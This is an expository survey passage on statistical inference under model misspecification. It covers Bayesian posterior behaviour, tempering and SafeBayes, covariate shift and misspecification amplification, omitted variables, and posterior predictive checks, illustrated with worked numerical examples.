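*The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) shows that, for smooth models with one best-fitting member, the posterior approaches a normal distribution in large samples, centered on the maximum likelihood estimate with variance A⁻¹/n. This is the usual variance rather than the sandwich variance, so a Bayesian who fits the Poisson model to the helpline data also reports an uncertainty of 0.22 instead of 0.45.

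Their example is a normal model that fixes the standard deviation at 1. If the real standard deviation is 2, a 95% credible interval covers the mean 67% of the time, and if it is 10, about 16%. If it is 0.5, the interval is twice as wide as it should be and almost never misses the mean, so misspecification can make a Bayesian too cautious as well as too confident.

Why use the posterior at all, then, if its derivation assumes a true model? Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews a justification that does without this assumption. Among all distributions q over the parameters, the posterior is the one that minimizes

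E_q[−log likelihood] + KL(q ‖ prior).

The first term rewards fitting the data and the second rewards staying close to the prior. Someone who accepts this trade-off can use the posterior even when they know the model is wrong. But the argument doesn't establish how often the resulting intervals will contain the best-fitting value, which the helpline analyst needs to know.

### A Bayesian regression that prefers complexity

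A method can also behave badly for a long time before it reaches the behavior that large-sample theorems describe. Grünwald and van Ommen's *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014, published in shorter form in 2017) showed this with ordinary linear regression.

The experiments used a Bayesian procedure with a series of nested models. The simplest model used none of the 50 available inputs, and each later model added the next input until all 50 were included. Every model assumed normal noise of the same size everywhere. This assumption was true in the control experiment, where the output was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise with a variance of 1/40.

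For each observation in the misspecified experiment, they tossed a fair coin to decide whether to set every input and the output to exactly zero or to generate the data as before but with a noise variance of 1/20. The average noise variance was again 1/40, and the best-fitting member was the same as in the control, with four inputs and the correct coefficients. The points at zero look helpful because they lie exactly on the true regression line.

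The procedure did very well in the control experiment. In the other experiment, it put most of its weight on models with far too many inputs. Up to about 100 observations, its squared prediction error, averaged over 30 runs, was roughly three times that of the best-fitting model in the set. It eventually recovered, but this took much longer with 100 available inputs than with 50. The extra inputs made no such difference in the control.

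The cause is that Bayesian prediction averages over many members, and the average can behave unlike any of them. At the zero points all inputs are zero, so complex models with different coefficients make nearly the same prediction. They disagree elsewhere, so their average is narrow at the zero points and spread out everywhere else. This matches the real pattern of noise better than any single member can, and the average assigns higher probability to the outcomes than the best-fitting member does. However, its central predictions are poor because the individual models have fitted noise.

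This also explains how the failure could occur despite a theorem of Andrew Barron's. He showed that even when the model is completely wrong, the total log-loss (the negative log-probability of each outcome, added up) of sequential Bayesian predictions can exceed that of the best-fitting member by only a small amount. When the best model has six parameters, as here, the excess grows like 3 log n, or about 14 after 100 observations, apart from a constant. A near-optimal log-loss implies a near-optimal squared error for a single normal regression model, but not for an average of several such models.

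Grünwald and van Ommen varied the setup and found that the problem persisted, in weaker form, when the easy points had a little scatter instead of being exactly zero. One standard prior avoided the problem until they increased the share of easy points. Several non-Bayesian ways of choosing the number of inputs, including cross-validation, also had severe problems with these data, so the failure is not limited to Bayesian methods.

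The experiments do not fully establish the "inconsistency" in the paper's title. With finitely many inputs, the procedure eventually finds the best-fitting member of the model. The experiments suggest, but cannot prove, that with infinitely many inputs it never would. Grünwald and John Langford proved such a result in 2007 for a more artificial classification problem. The paper describes its data as "evilly chosen" and does not settle how often real data cause the same problem. The experiments do refute the common assumption that a Bayesian fit to a simple wrong model will find its best-fitting member about as quickly as a fit to a correct one.

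### Tempering the posterior

One proposed repair gives the data less influence. A *tempered posterior* raises the likelihood to a power η, usually between 0 and 1:

posterior weight of θ ∝ prior(θ) × likelihood(θ)^η.

With η = 1, tempering is ordinary Bayesian inference, and with η = 0 the data have no influence. In large samples, tempering multiplies the posterior precision by η. For the helpline, η = A/B = 1/4 gives the posterior exactly the right width, as if the analyst had 25 Poisson counts instead of 100.

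With several parameters, a single power may not be enough. Suppose the analyst also fits a second helpline whose calls really are Poisson. The correct η is 1/4 for the first line and 1 for the second. Using 1/4 for both makes the second interval twice as wide as necessary, while using 1 for both leaves the first with 67% coverage. Jewson notes that in general no single power can match the sandwich for all parameters, and describes methods that change the shape of the log-likelihood instead. Hoff and Wakefield build their likelihood from the sandwich distribution itself. In a small simulation of regression with uneven noise, their intervals became more accurate when the prior information was good.

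The exponent η must also be chosen. Grünwald and van Ommen found that the obvious Bayesian approach, which treats η as another unknown and picks the value under which the data are most probable, tends to select values near 1 and so leaves the problem in place. This is because the approach judges η by the log-loss of the averaged prediction, on which the faulty posterior already does well.

Their alternative, SafeBayes, tries a range of exponents and predicts each observation from the ones before it. It scores the members of the posterior separately and averages their log-losses, instead of scoring their averaged prediction, so a posterior that does well only by mixing bad members gets a poor score. In a version of the experiment with polynomials and 100 observations, SafeBayes selected an exponent of about 0.4 and avoided the overfitting. In the main experiment it needed about twice as many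 observations as in the control to reach a given error, as one would expect when half the observations carry almost no information. When the model was correct, it did only slightly worse than ordinary Bayesian inference.

Swinburne and Perez made the opposite choice for atomic simulation, scoring the mixture because they wanted a spread of models that covers the data. Neither score is right for every purpose. In a related experiment, Grünwald and van Ommen chose the exponent η by cross-validation, which worked well with squared error but very badly with log-loss. Jewson lists other methods for setting η, some designed to give correct coverage under repeated sampling and others to match the information in an experiment. An analyst therefore has to decide what the posterior is for before choosing η.

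The theoretical guarantee for SafeBayes requires a limit on how much the probability of an outcome can differ between members of the model, which a normal regression model does not satisfy. It also applies only to an average of the posteriors from every stage of the data, not to the final posterior. The evidence that SafeBayes works for linear regression is therefore experimental. Letting the model have different noise levels would be a more natural remedy for this fault, if the analyst knew to look for it.

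### When a wrong model still answers the question

Tempering changes how quickly the posterior narrows, but not which member fits best. Whether that member is useful depends on the question. The Poisson model for the helpline gets the mean right because the slope of its log-likelihood depends on the data only through the difference between the count and the mean. Normal models of a mean and logistic models of a yes-or-no outcome share this property. The coefficients of a regression are likewise right if its model of the average outcome is right, and the sandwich formula gives suitable standard errors for them.

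Grünwald and van Ommen show that in a normal regression model with a fitted variance, the best-fitting variance equals the model's actual average squared error. The fitted variance therefore correctly measures how well the model predicts overall, but it can still be wrong at every individual input. In their experiment, the best-fitting member has a noise variance of 1/40 everywhere, while the real variance is either 0 or 1/20.

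The helpline model is inaccurate for unusual days. Suppose the counts follow a negative binomial distribution, a common model for counts with extra variation, with the same mean of 5 but a variance of 20. About 10% of days then have no calls, while the Poisson model predicts 0.7%. If the staff can handle at most 14 calls a day, the Poisson model predicts that they will be overwhelmed about once in twelve years, but it actually happens about every 24 days. A manager can use the fitted model to estimate the yearly total, but not to plan for busy days. A predictive check on the number of very quiet or very busy days would reveal the discrepancy.

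Outliers can make even the mean the wrong target. If a thermometer normally reads around 20 degrees but sticks at 100 for 1% of its readings, the best-fitting normal distribution has a mean of 20.8. That is the correct average reading but a poor estimate of the room's temperature. Jewson describes Bayesian methods that replace the log-likelihood with a loss that limits the influence of extreme observations, which moves the target back towards 20. However, such a loss has no natural scale. Doubling it narrows the posterior without changing the target, so the analyst again has to calibrate the width separately.

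When the model for the average outcome is wrong, its best-fitting member can still be useful for prediction. The line fitted to the parabola remains the best line for predicting new points from the same distribution, but it estimates the effect of changing x poorly. At x = 0.9, the line has a slope of 1, while the true curve has a slope of 1.8.

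## Theory of why a misspecified model fails when the inputs change

The line y = x − 1/6 is the best straight-line predictor for the curve y = x² when the inputs are uniform on [0, 1]. Suppose the inputs in use are uniform on [1, 2] instead. The curve stays the same, so this is a covariate shift. At x = 1 the line is only 1/6 too low, but at x = 2 it predicts 1.83 where the true value is 4. Its average squared error on the new interval is about 1.34, which is 241 times its training error.

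A line fitted to data from [1, 2] does far better there. It is y = 3x − 13/6, and its average squared error is again 1/180, so a straight line can fit the curve as well on the new interval as on the old one. The two lines differ by 2(x − 1), and the average square of that difference on [1, 2] is 4/3, or 240/180. The old line's average squared error on [1, 2] is therefore 241/180, of which 1/180 arises because no line matches the curve and 240/180 because the line was fitted to the old interval.

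### Why the best-fitting member moves

In a well-specified family, the same member is best at every input. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof for models fitted by likelihood. At any input, the true member's average log-probability minus any other member's is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the true member is best for any mix of inputs. For example, if the true function is a parabola, a parabola fitted to noiseless data from [0, 1] also makes no error on [1, 2].

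A misspecified family has no member that matches the true function at every input. For example, when a line is fitted to a curve over an interval, the best line can move closer to the curve in one place only by moving away from it in another. The distribution of the training inputs determines how much each place counts, so a different distribution gives a different best-fitting member.

With noisy data, a shift makes even a well-specified model less accurate. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that the excess loss in use, compared with the true member, is roughly proportional to

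Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n.

I_S is the curvature matrix A from the sandwich formula, computed for the training inputs. It measures how precisely the training data determine the parameters. I_T is the same matrix computed for the inputs the model receives in use, and it measures how strongly a parameter error affects predictions on those inputs. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

For regression with normal noise, multiplying this expression by the noise variance gives the average squared error beyond the noise. A parabola has three parameters, so the trace is 3 without a shift. It is 255 when the inputs shift from [0, 1] to [1, 2]. With 100 observations and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, this shift raises the excess error from 0.0003 to about 0.026. The excess error on [1, 2] shrinks as data accumulate, falling to about 0.0003 after 10,000 observations.

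Ge and colleagues also proved that no method, even one designed for the shift, can beat maximum likelihood here by more than a constant factor. Their result does not require a bounded density ratio, and in this example the ratio is infinite because no training input lies above 1.

### Weighting the training data

For a misspecified model, Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proposed counting each training observation in proportion to how much more common its input is in use than in training. The method rests on an identity,

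E_use[loss] = E_train[w(x) × loss],

where w(x) is the density ratio. The weighted training loss then has the same average as the loss in use, so with unlimited data the weighted fit finds the best-fitting member for the new inputs. Shimodaira showed that these weights are the optimal choice for a misspecified model in large samples.

Weighting cannot help if all the training inputs lie in [0, 1] and all the inputs in use lie in [1, 2], because there are no training inputs in the new range to weight. If instead 1% of the training inputs come from [1, 2], the best unweighted line is about y = 1.12x − 0.22, and its average squared error on [1, 2] is 1.05. The density ratio is then 100 on [1, 2] and zero below 1, so the weighted fit depends only on the training inputs in [1, 2] and gives y = 3x − 13/6.

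Weighting increases the variance of the estimate. The weighted estimate has a sandwich variance like the one in the previous section, but the middle matrix B contains the squared density ratio. Only about ten of the 1,000 observations in this example affect the weighted fit.

When the model is well specified, weighting only adds error. Shimodaira showed that the ordinary unweighted fit is then optimal in large samples. If the analyst fits a parabola to those 1,000 observations, again with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the excess error on [1, 2] is about 0.0007 without weights and 0.003 with them. When the model is misspecified and the sample is of moderate size, the best weights lie between no weighting and the full density ratio. One can get such weights by raising the density ratio to a power between 0 and 1. Shimodaira chose the weights with a criterion that estimates the expected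 loss.

Ge and colleagues extended the analysis of weighting to finite samples, but only for a bounded density ratio. Their proof that weighting is the best possible method covers only specially constructed misspecified problems, and is much weaker than their result for well-specified ones.

In practice, analysts do not know the density ratio either, so they usually estimate it from the training inputs and a set of inputs collected in use, whose outcomes they don't need. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, warn against estimating the two densities separately and dividing one by the other, because the division magnifies the errors. Even good direct estimates of the ratio typically improve more slowly with sample size than estimates of a simple regression's parameters, and the remaining error biases the regression.

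Their remedy needs a second estimate, f̂(x), of the average outcome at each input, which can come from a flexible method. The analyst uses f̂ to fill in the missing outcomes for the inputs seen in use, fits the simple model to them, and then corrects the fit with a weighted comparison of f̂ and the real outcomes in the training data. The corrected fit converges to the right line if either the density ratio or f̂ is right in the limit. An analyst who trusts f̂ could predict with it directly, so the method is most useful to someone who wants the coefficients of a simple model.

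### How much worse the error can get

Often nobody knows in advance where the inputs will move. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, asked how badly ordinary least squares can do in that case. They make four assumptions:

- The average outcome at each input, f*(x), is the same in training and in use.
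- The density ratio never exceeds some finite number C∞.
- The model family contains a predictor f̄ that is within ε∞ of f* at every input.
- The family F is finite, and all outcomes and predictions lie between −1 and 1.

The third assumption is stricter than assuming a small average error. It guarantees that f̄ has an average squared error of at most ε∞² however the inputs change. Ideally, least squares would do about as well.

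With unlimited data, least squares picks a predictor whose training error is no larger than that of f̄, and so is at most ε∞². The predictor's error in use is the average, over the training distribution, of its squared error multiplied by the density ratio. This is at most C∞ times the training error, and therefore at most C∞ε∞².

For n observations, Amortila and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the error in use is at most

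C∞ × [ 3ε∞² + 56 log(|F|/δ) / (3n) ],

where |F| is the number of predictors in the family. The second term is ignorance and vanishes as data accumulate. The first term remains. Amortila and colleagues call this *misspecification amplification*, since the density ratio multiplies an error that f̄ would have kept at ε∞².

They also show that a better proof could not remove the factor C∞. Suppose ε∞ = 0.1 and C∞ = 25. The training inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and each outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so f* is 0.5 everywhere. When the model is used, the inputs are uniform on [0, 0.04], where they are 25 times as dense as in training. The family has two members. One predicts 0.6 everywhere. The other predicts 0.999 on [0, 0.04] and the correct value, 0.5, everywhere else.

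| Predictor | Squared error in training | Squared error in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 everywhere | 0.0100 | 0.010 |
| 0.5, but 0.999 on [0, 0.04] | 0.00996 | 0.249 |

With enough data, least squares picks the second predictor because its training error is slightly lower. That predictor's error in use is nearly 0.25, the value of C∞ε∞², although the family contains a predictor with an error of 0.01. More training data would only make this choice more certain. The construction works for any values with √C∞ × ε∞ ≤ 1/2, and the values here are at that limit.

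Ge and colleagues argue that the well-specified case is becoming more relevant because large modern models can approximate almost any relationship. But an approximation may not be enough, because if a better model family reduces ε∞ to 0.01 and the density ratio rises to 2,500, the error in use can again be nearly 0.25.

The lower bound describes a worst case, though, in which the second predictor concentrates all its error on the small region that matters. Many families have no member that can do this. For the line y = x − 1/6, a shift from [0, 1] to [0, 0.04] raises the average squared error from 0.0056 to 0.022. The bound C∞ε∞² is much larger, at 0.39, because the density ratio is 25 and the smallest possible ε∞ for a line is 1/8. Amortila and colleagues list as an open question how common and serious the amplification is in practice.

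### Disagreement-based regression

If someone knew that the inputs would fall in [0, 0.04], weighting would solve the problem in the table. Without that knowledge, the obvious alternatives to least squares also fail. One is to average predictors, but in this example the best average gives each predictor half the weight, and its error in use is 0.09. Another is to minimize the largest miss instead of the average squared miss, which can give the wrong prediction even without a shift. If an outcome is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, the correct prediction is 1/4, but this method gives 1/2 because that lowers the largest miss from 3/4 to 1/2.

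Amortila and colleagues propose *disagreement-based regression*, which compares predictors in pairs:

1. Choose a threshold τ of at least 3ε∞.
2. For each pair of predictors f and g, keep only the training observations at which their predictions differ by τ or more.
3. On those observations, add up the squared errors of f, subtract those of g, and divide by the total number of observations n.
4. Give f the largest value that this difference takes over all possible rivals g.
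5. Select the f for which that largest value is smallest.

With ε∞ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.3. The two predictors in the example differ by 0.1 on most of the range and by 0.399 on [0, 0.04], so the method compares them only on [0, 0.04]. The constant 0.6 is clearly better there. Least squares selected the other predictor because of its small advantage elsewhere, which this method ignores.

This works in general because f̄ is within ε∞ of the truth everywhere. If f differs from f̄ by at least 3ε∞ at some input, it is at least 2ε∞ from the truth there, so f̄ is better at that input. A predictor with many such inputs scores badly against f̄. Where f differs from f̄ by less than 3ε∞, it is within 4ε∞ of the truth, and ignoring those inputs costs at most 16ε∞² in squared error. The proof adds another ε∞² and arrives at an error in use of at most

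17ε∞² + a constant × C∞ log(|F|/δ) / n.

The density ratio now multiplies only the term that vanishes with more data. In the example, the limit is 0.17, compared with 0.25 for least squares. The method does better than this guarantee, since it selects the predictor with an error of 0.01. Least squares has the stronger guarantee for density ratios below 17, so the new method helps mainly when the shift is severe. With ε∞ = 0.01 and C∞ = 2,500, the limit is 0.0017 for the new method and 0.25 for least squares. Amortila and colleagues can lower the factor 17 to 10, but the vanishing term then shrinks more slowly, like 1/√n.

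The user has to know ε∞ to set the threshold, but doesn't have to know anything about the inputs in use. Amortila and colleagues also give a version that doesn't require knowing ε∞. It runs the method for a series of thresholds, each twice the last, and lists the predictors that score nearly best at each. It then finds the smallest threshold for which some predictor appears on that threshold's list and on the lists for all larger thresholds, and uses that predictor. The guarantee stays almost the same.

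The assumption that some member is close to the truth at every input is harder to avoid. If the family is only accurate on average over the training inputs, it might contain only the second predictor in the table, and then no method that selects a member can do well. The method also seems impractical to compute as it stands. It compares all pairs of predictors, and the threshold makes the objective jump as predictions change, so a neural network can't be trained on it by gradient descent in the usual way. So far, the method is mainly a proof that the training data contain enough information to avoid the amplification.

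### Shifts that come from the model's own choices

A model's own decisions can change its inputs. In *offline reinforcement learning*, a system learns from a log of past decisions and their results, then makes its own decisions, which lead to situations that were rarer in the log. Amortila and colleagues put their regression into a standard offline algorithm. The loss due to misspecification can grow like ε∞√C with the original algorithm, where C limits how many times more often the new decisions lead to a given situation than the old ones did. With their version, it grows like ε∞, so the guarantee improves by a factor of about five when C = 25. Earlier lower bounds show that if the data satisfy only a weaker condition on coverage, no method can avoid the amplification without an impractical amount of data.

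Scientists also cause a shift when they let a model choose the next experiment. A common approach is to pick the input with the largest expected information gain about the parameters. For a line with noisy outcomes on [0, 1], the most informative inputs are the two ends. If the true function is the parabola, fitting a line to observations split evenly between 0 and 1 gives y = x. Its average squared error over the whole interval is 1/30, six times that of the best line, which fitting to random inputs would have given.

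Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split the error in use into three terms:

E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)].

Here f̂ is the fitted predictor and f̄ is the member with the lowest error in use. The last term is positive if f̂ departs from f̄ in the direction in which f̄ is already wrong, and negative if the departure tends to cancel f̄'s error. It cannot reduce the total error below that of f̄, because no member has a lower error. The last term is zero for lines fitted by least squares, so the error of 1/30 is 1/180 plus 1/36. In the example with ε∞ = 0.1 and C∞ = 25, the terms are about 0.01, 0.16 and 0.08.

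Tang and colleagues therefore choose experiments that are informative, resemble the inputs in use, and shift the fit to counter the model's bias. In their tests, this did better than using either or both of the first two criteria. The theoretical support is weaker. Their upper bound on the error contains the last term averaged over the training inputs. With unlimited data, the bound is 0.65 in this example, while the simple two-step argument gives 0.25.

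A language model also changes its own inputs, because it predicts each word or word fragment from text that includes its earlier output. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) compare a trained model's error over a whole sequence with that of the best model in its family. When a misspecified model is trained on next-token prediction, the ratio of these errors grows with the length of the sequence. They prove that another method can keep the ratio constant, but that no next-token objective can make it grow more slowly than in proportion to the length. As with disagreement-based regression, the data would allow a better result than the usual training method gives.

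*Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) continues the research on weighting. It studies families of smooth functions built from kernels, which measure the similarity between inputs. In this setting, misspecification typically means that the true function is rougher than the functions in the family, which makes it harder to learn.

### When ignorance is enough

A large error on new inputs does not prove that the model is misspecified. The table below gives the expected squared distance from the true curve y = x² after fitting 100 evenly spread observations from [0, 1], with noise of standard deviation 0.1.

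| Family | Error on [0, 1] | Error on [1, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 0.006 | 1.3 |
| Parabolas | 0.0003 | 0.026 |
| Cubics | 0.0004 | 0.6 |
| Polynomials of degree five | 0.0006 | about 400 |

Every family except the lines contains the true function. The polynomials of degree five are about ten times as accurate as the line on [0, 1], but their expected error on [1, 2] is about 300 times the line's, because many of them fit the training data almost equally well and then diverge rapidly outside the interval. This error comes only from not knowing which polynomial is the true one, and it is inversely proportional to the number of observations. After a million observations it is about 0.04, while the line's error is still 1.3.

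A more flexible family may not improve even then. Suppose a family consists of all functions x² + c × max(0, x − 1). Many neural networks use terms like the second one as building blocks. It is zero for every input up to 1, so all values of c fit data from [0, 1] equally well, however many observations there are. If training happens to end at c = 2, the error on [1, 2] is 4/3, almost the same as the line's 241/180. The theorem of Ge and colleagues excludes such families because it requires the training data to determine every parameter.

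Telling the two failures apart requires outcomes from the new range. With data from both intervals, fitting the flexible family gives c = 0 and no error, while the best single line for [0, 2] still has an average squared error of 16/180, or 0.089. An OOD detector that uses only the inputs cannot make this distinction. It would flag every input above 1 both for the line, which fails there, and for a well-trained parabola, which remains accurate.

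### A variable the model never sees

An omitted variable can cause a failure that such a detector would miss. Suppose a shop's weekly sales are y = x + z, where x is its spending on online advertising and z its spending on posters. For years the shop spends equal amounts on the two, so z = x. A model that receives only x learns y = 2x and makes no errors. Then the shop stops buying posters, and z becomes 0. Sales now equal x, but the model still predicts 2x. If x is uniform on [0, 1], the average squared error rises from 0 to 1/3.

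For the model, the relation between x and y has changed, which is a concept shift, even though the law that produces sales is the same. The distribution of x has not changed, so the density ratio is 1 everywhere and weighting has no effect. Disagreement-based regression would not help either, because it assumes that the average outcome at each x stays fixed.

Like the regression of income on schooling, y = 2x correctly describes the old data but is wrong as a claim about cause and effect. The old data on x and y would not reveal this error.

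If the shop also records z, it can fit a model of the form ax + bz, which includes the true relationship. But it still can't tell what a and b are, because while z = x, every pair with a + b = 2 fits perfectly, including a = 2 and b = 0, which is the faulty model again. The old data can determine a and b only if the two budgets sometimes differed. If z had scattered around x with a standard deviation of 0.1, and sales had noise of the same size, 100 weeks of data would give the coefficient of z with a standard error of about 0.1. If the budgets never differed, the shop would have to vary one of them on purpose.

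### The four cases

The table covers four cases, in which the model is either well-specified or misspecified and its inputs either shift or don't. It assumes that the relation between inputs and outputs stays fixed and that training data is unlimited. Errors exclude noise, and the model in the polynomial example is trained on [0, 1].

| Family | Inputs in use | What happens | In the example | What helps |
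|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-specified | As in training | The error disappears | Parabola on [0, 1]: 0 | Nothing more needed |
| Well-specified | Shifted | The error disappears if the training data determine all parameters; otherwise it can be large | Parabola on [1, 2]: 0 | Outcomes from the new range, if parameters are undetermined |
| Misspecified | As in training | The error settles at that of the best-fitting member | Line on [0, 1]: 1/180 | A family closer to the truth |
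| Misspecified | Shifted | Training finds the best member for the wrong inputs, and the error can grow by up to the largest density ratio | Line on [1, 2]: 241/180 | A family closer to the truth; weighting, if the ranges overlap |

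## Theory of when a surprising observation counts against the model

When a fitted model gives an observation a very low probability, there are at least three possible explanations. The observation may be a rare draw from the process the model describes, it may come from some other process, such as a sensor fault, or it may be ordinary and the model wrong. People who build anomaly detectors usually have the second explanation in mind. Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, defines an anomaly as a data point generated by a different process from the one that generated the normal data. One common score for finding such points is the *surprise*, −log P(x), where P is the fitted distribution of normal data.

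The surprise depends only on the observation x and the model P, so an observation gets the same score whether it is surprising because of chance, a fault or a bad model.

Suppose 1,000 measurement errors follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has much heavier tails. Its variance is 3, so the best-fitting normal distribution has a standard deviation of 1.73. The table gives the average number of errors beyond various distances from the mean.

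| Distance in fitted standard deviations | Expected under the normal model | Expected under the true process |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 | 317 | 182 |
| More than 2 | 46 | 41 |
| More than 3 | 2.7 | 14 |
| More than 5 | 0.0006 | 3 |

A detector with a threshold of three standard deviations flags about 14 errors. An engineer who trusts the model and doubts these observations will look for a fault behind each one and find none. A statistician who trusts the observations can use the same 14 points to test the model, and will reject it. If the errors were normal, 14 or more would lie beyond three standard deviations in only about one in a million samples, and three or more would lie beyond five standard deviations in about three in a hundred billion.

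### Evidence that separates the explanations

Repetition is the best evidence against chance. Under the normal model, a sample of 1,000 has about one chance in 1,750 of containing any point beyond five standard deviations. Someone who monitors 10,000 such samples should expect about six of these points, so a single one means little unless we know how many observations were searched. Three in one sample rule out chance, but a recurring fault could still have produced them.

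The inputs at which surprises occur can help show whether they count against the model. *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996) studies deaths among holders of an insurance policy at each age from 35 to 64. In a comment published with the paper, David Draper assumed only that the death rate never falls with age. For each of the two ages that fitted worst, he predicted the number of deaths from the data for all the other ages. He predicted about 6 deaths at age 46, where there were 13, and about 17 at age 63, where there were 6.

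Draper scored each death count by how many times more probable the most likely count was than the observed one. Ages 46 and 63 had similar scores, 19 and 27, but he interpreted them differently. He knew of no reason for the excess deaths at 46, and one age in 30 may be this far off by chance. At the oldest ages, deaths were generally lower than Gelman and colleagues' model predicted, and the insurer had probably turned away older people in poor health. Such screening makes the assumption that death rates rise with age wrong for policyholders, even if it is right for the population.

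A model can also fail without any single observation being surprising. Gelman and colleagues describe a brain scan with gamma-ray counts in 22,464 bins. If the model were right, the squared differences between observed and predicted counts, each divided by the count's expected variance, would add up to no more than about 23,000. The total was about 30,000. The average squared difference was only a third larger than expected, but the total was 35 standard deviations too high.

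Another way to separate the explanations is to write down an alternative and compare probabilities. At exactly five fitted standard deviations, the density of the Student t distribution is about 630 times that of the normal. Suppose that one measurement in a thousand is a fault, equally likely to give any value from −50 to 50. If the other errors are normal, this observation is a fault with probability 92%. If they follow the Student t distribution, the probability is 2%. So even with a precise description of the faults, the answer depends on the model of fault-free data, which is in doubt. A maintenance record showing that the sensor was disconnected at the time would identify the observation as a fault without either model.

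### Predictive checks

*Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), by George Box, divides a Bayesian model into a part for estimation and a part for criticism:

p(y, θ) = p(θ | y) × p(y).

The posterior, p(θ | y), only compares parameter values with one another. The predictive distribution, p(y), gives the probability that the whole model assigned to the data in advance. Box (1982) argued that Bayesian inference completely solves estimation, but that the essential part of model criticism needs a frequentist justification, based on the data the model would produce in repeated sampling.

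A *predictive check* makes that comparison by simulation:

1. Draw a parameter value θ.
2. Simulate a data set of the same size as the real one from the model with that θ.
3. Calculate a chosen statistic T, such as the largest absolute value, for the simulated data and for the real data.
4. Repeat many times and report the share of simulated data sets in which T is at least as large as in the real data. This share is the p-value.

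Box's *prior predictive check* draws θ from the prior, while the *posterior predictive check* draws it from the posterior. Rubin's *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician* (1984) gave the posterior check a formal Bayesian definition. Gelman and colleagues extended it to statistics that depend on θ as well as the data, such as the total squared error. They compare the statistic's real and simulated values at each draw of θ and recommend plotting them, because a plot also shows the size of the misfit. The procedure needs only the ability to simulate, so researchers can also test simulators whose likelihood they cannot write down.

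The prior and posterior checks can disagree sharply. Gelman and colleagues fit a normal model with standard deviation 1 and unknown mean to 100 observations with a mean of 5.1 and a maximum of 8.1. In the posterior check, 15% of simulated data sets have a larger maximum, so the data look ordinary. If the prior allows means anywhere between −100,000 and 100,000, almost every data set in the prior check has a far larger maximum, and the observed maximum looks impossibly small. That counts against the prior, which an analyst may have made wide only for convenience.

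In 1,000 measurement errors simulated from the fitted normal model, the largest absolute value is typically about 3.4 fitted standard deviations. In 1,000 errors from the true process, it is typically about 8.4, so a posterior check on this maximum rejects the model.

A rejected model can still be useful. Gelman and colleagues cite a model of US elections that predicted the party holding a seat would lose it in 13.0% to 14.3% of races. The real figure was 12.6%. The gap was clear evidence of misfit, but it was too small to matter for estimating the advantage of being the incumbent.

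Statisticians disagree about whether to reject a model before they have a better one. Gelman and colleagues argue that an analyst can, just as a consumer can refuse a defective product even if it is the only one for sale. Draper objects that every choice of statistic implies some alternative, and Gelman and colleagues concede that they had alternatives in mind when choosing theirs. Still, an analyst can suspect that death rates do not always rise with age before having a full model of how they fall.

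In *P Values for Composite Null Models*, Bayarri and Berger (2000) would use p-values only to explore, and compare models directly once someone has stated an alternative. They also warn against reading too much into a moderately small p-value, because by their calibration a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to odds of only about 2.5 to 1 against the model.

### Using the data twice

A posterior check uses the same data to fit the model and to test it. Bayarri and Berger object that this makes the check too lenient. One of their examples is a model in which readings are normally distributed around zero with an unknown spread.

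Suppose four readings have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The model fixes the mean at zero, so it can fit these readings only with a large standard deviation, about 50. Under the fitted model, the mean of four readings has a standard deviation of 25, so the observed mean is only two standard deviations from zero. The p-value is 4.6% if the analyst plugs in the fitted standard deviation, and about 12% in a posterior check with Bayarri and Berger's prior. No four readings could give a lower p-value by either method, however far from zero they were.

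Anomaly detectors have the same weakness when the data used to fit them include the anomalies. If an engineer fits a mean and standard deviation to ten readings, none of those readings can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, because an extreme reading increases the standard deviation as well as its own distance from the mean.

If the model is true, an ideal p-value is below 0.05 in 5% of samples, below 0.1 in 10%, and so on. Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura proved that posterior predictive p-values can stay too close to one half, even in large samples, if the statistic's average value depends on the parameters. Bayarri and Berger's remedy is to fit the model without the information contained in the statistic. In the example, this means estimating the spread from the scatter of the four readings around their own mean, which lowers the p-value to about three in a billion.

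According to Bayarri and Berger's *Rejoinder* (2000), Michael Evans argued that the only way to avoid using the data twice is to fit the model on one part and test it on another. Draper applied the same idea to age 63, whose score was 27 when he left it out of the fit and 9 when he included it. Gelman and colleagues answer that a suitable part to leave out can be hard to find in small or highly structured data sets, and that leaving out an influential observation can greatly change the fit.

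Gelman (2010) denies that the data are used twice, since the analyst conditions on them only once. On this view, a posterior p-value of 0.4 means that, if the model is true, there is a 40% chance that T will be larger in a repetition of the experiment. Rubin, in his comment on the 1996 paper, adds that rejecting true models less often than the nominal rate is not a bad thing. But this does not answer Bayarri and Berger, who worry about false models that the check fails to reject.

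Gelman (2013), in *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values*, gives one example in favor of the posterior check and one against it. In the first, a single observation of 500 comes from a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation 1, and the mean has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. The prior check gives a p-value of about three in ten million, while the posterior check gives 0.486. Gelman prefers the posterior check here because the estimate of the mean, 499.95, is as good as one could want, even though the prior was poor.

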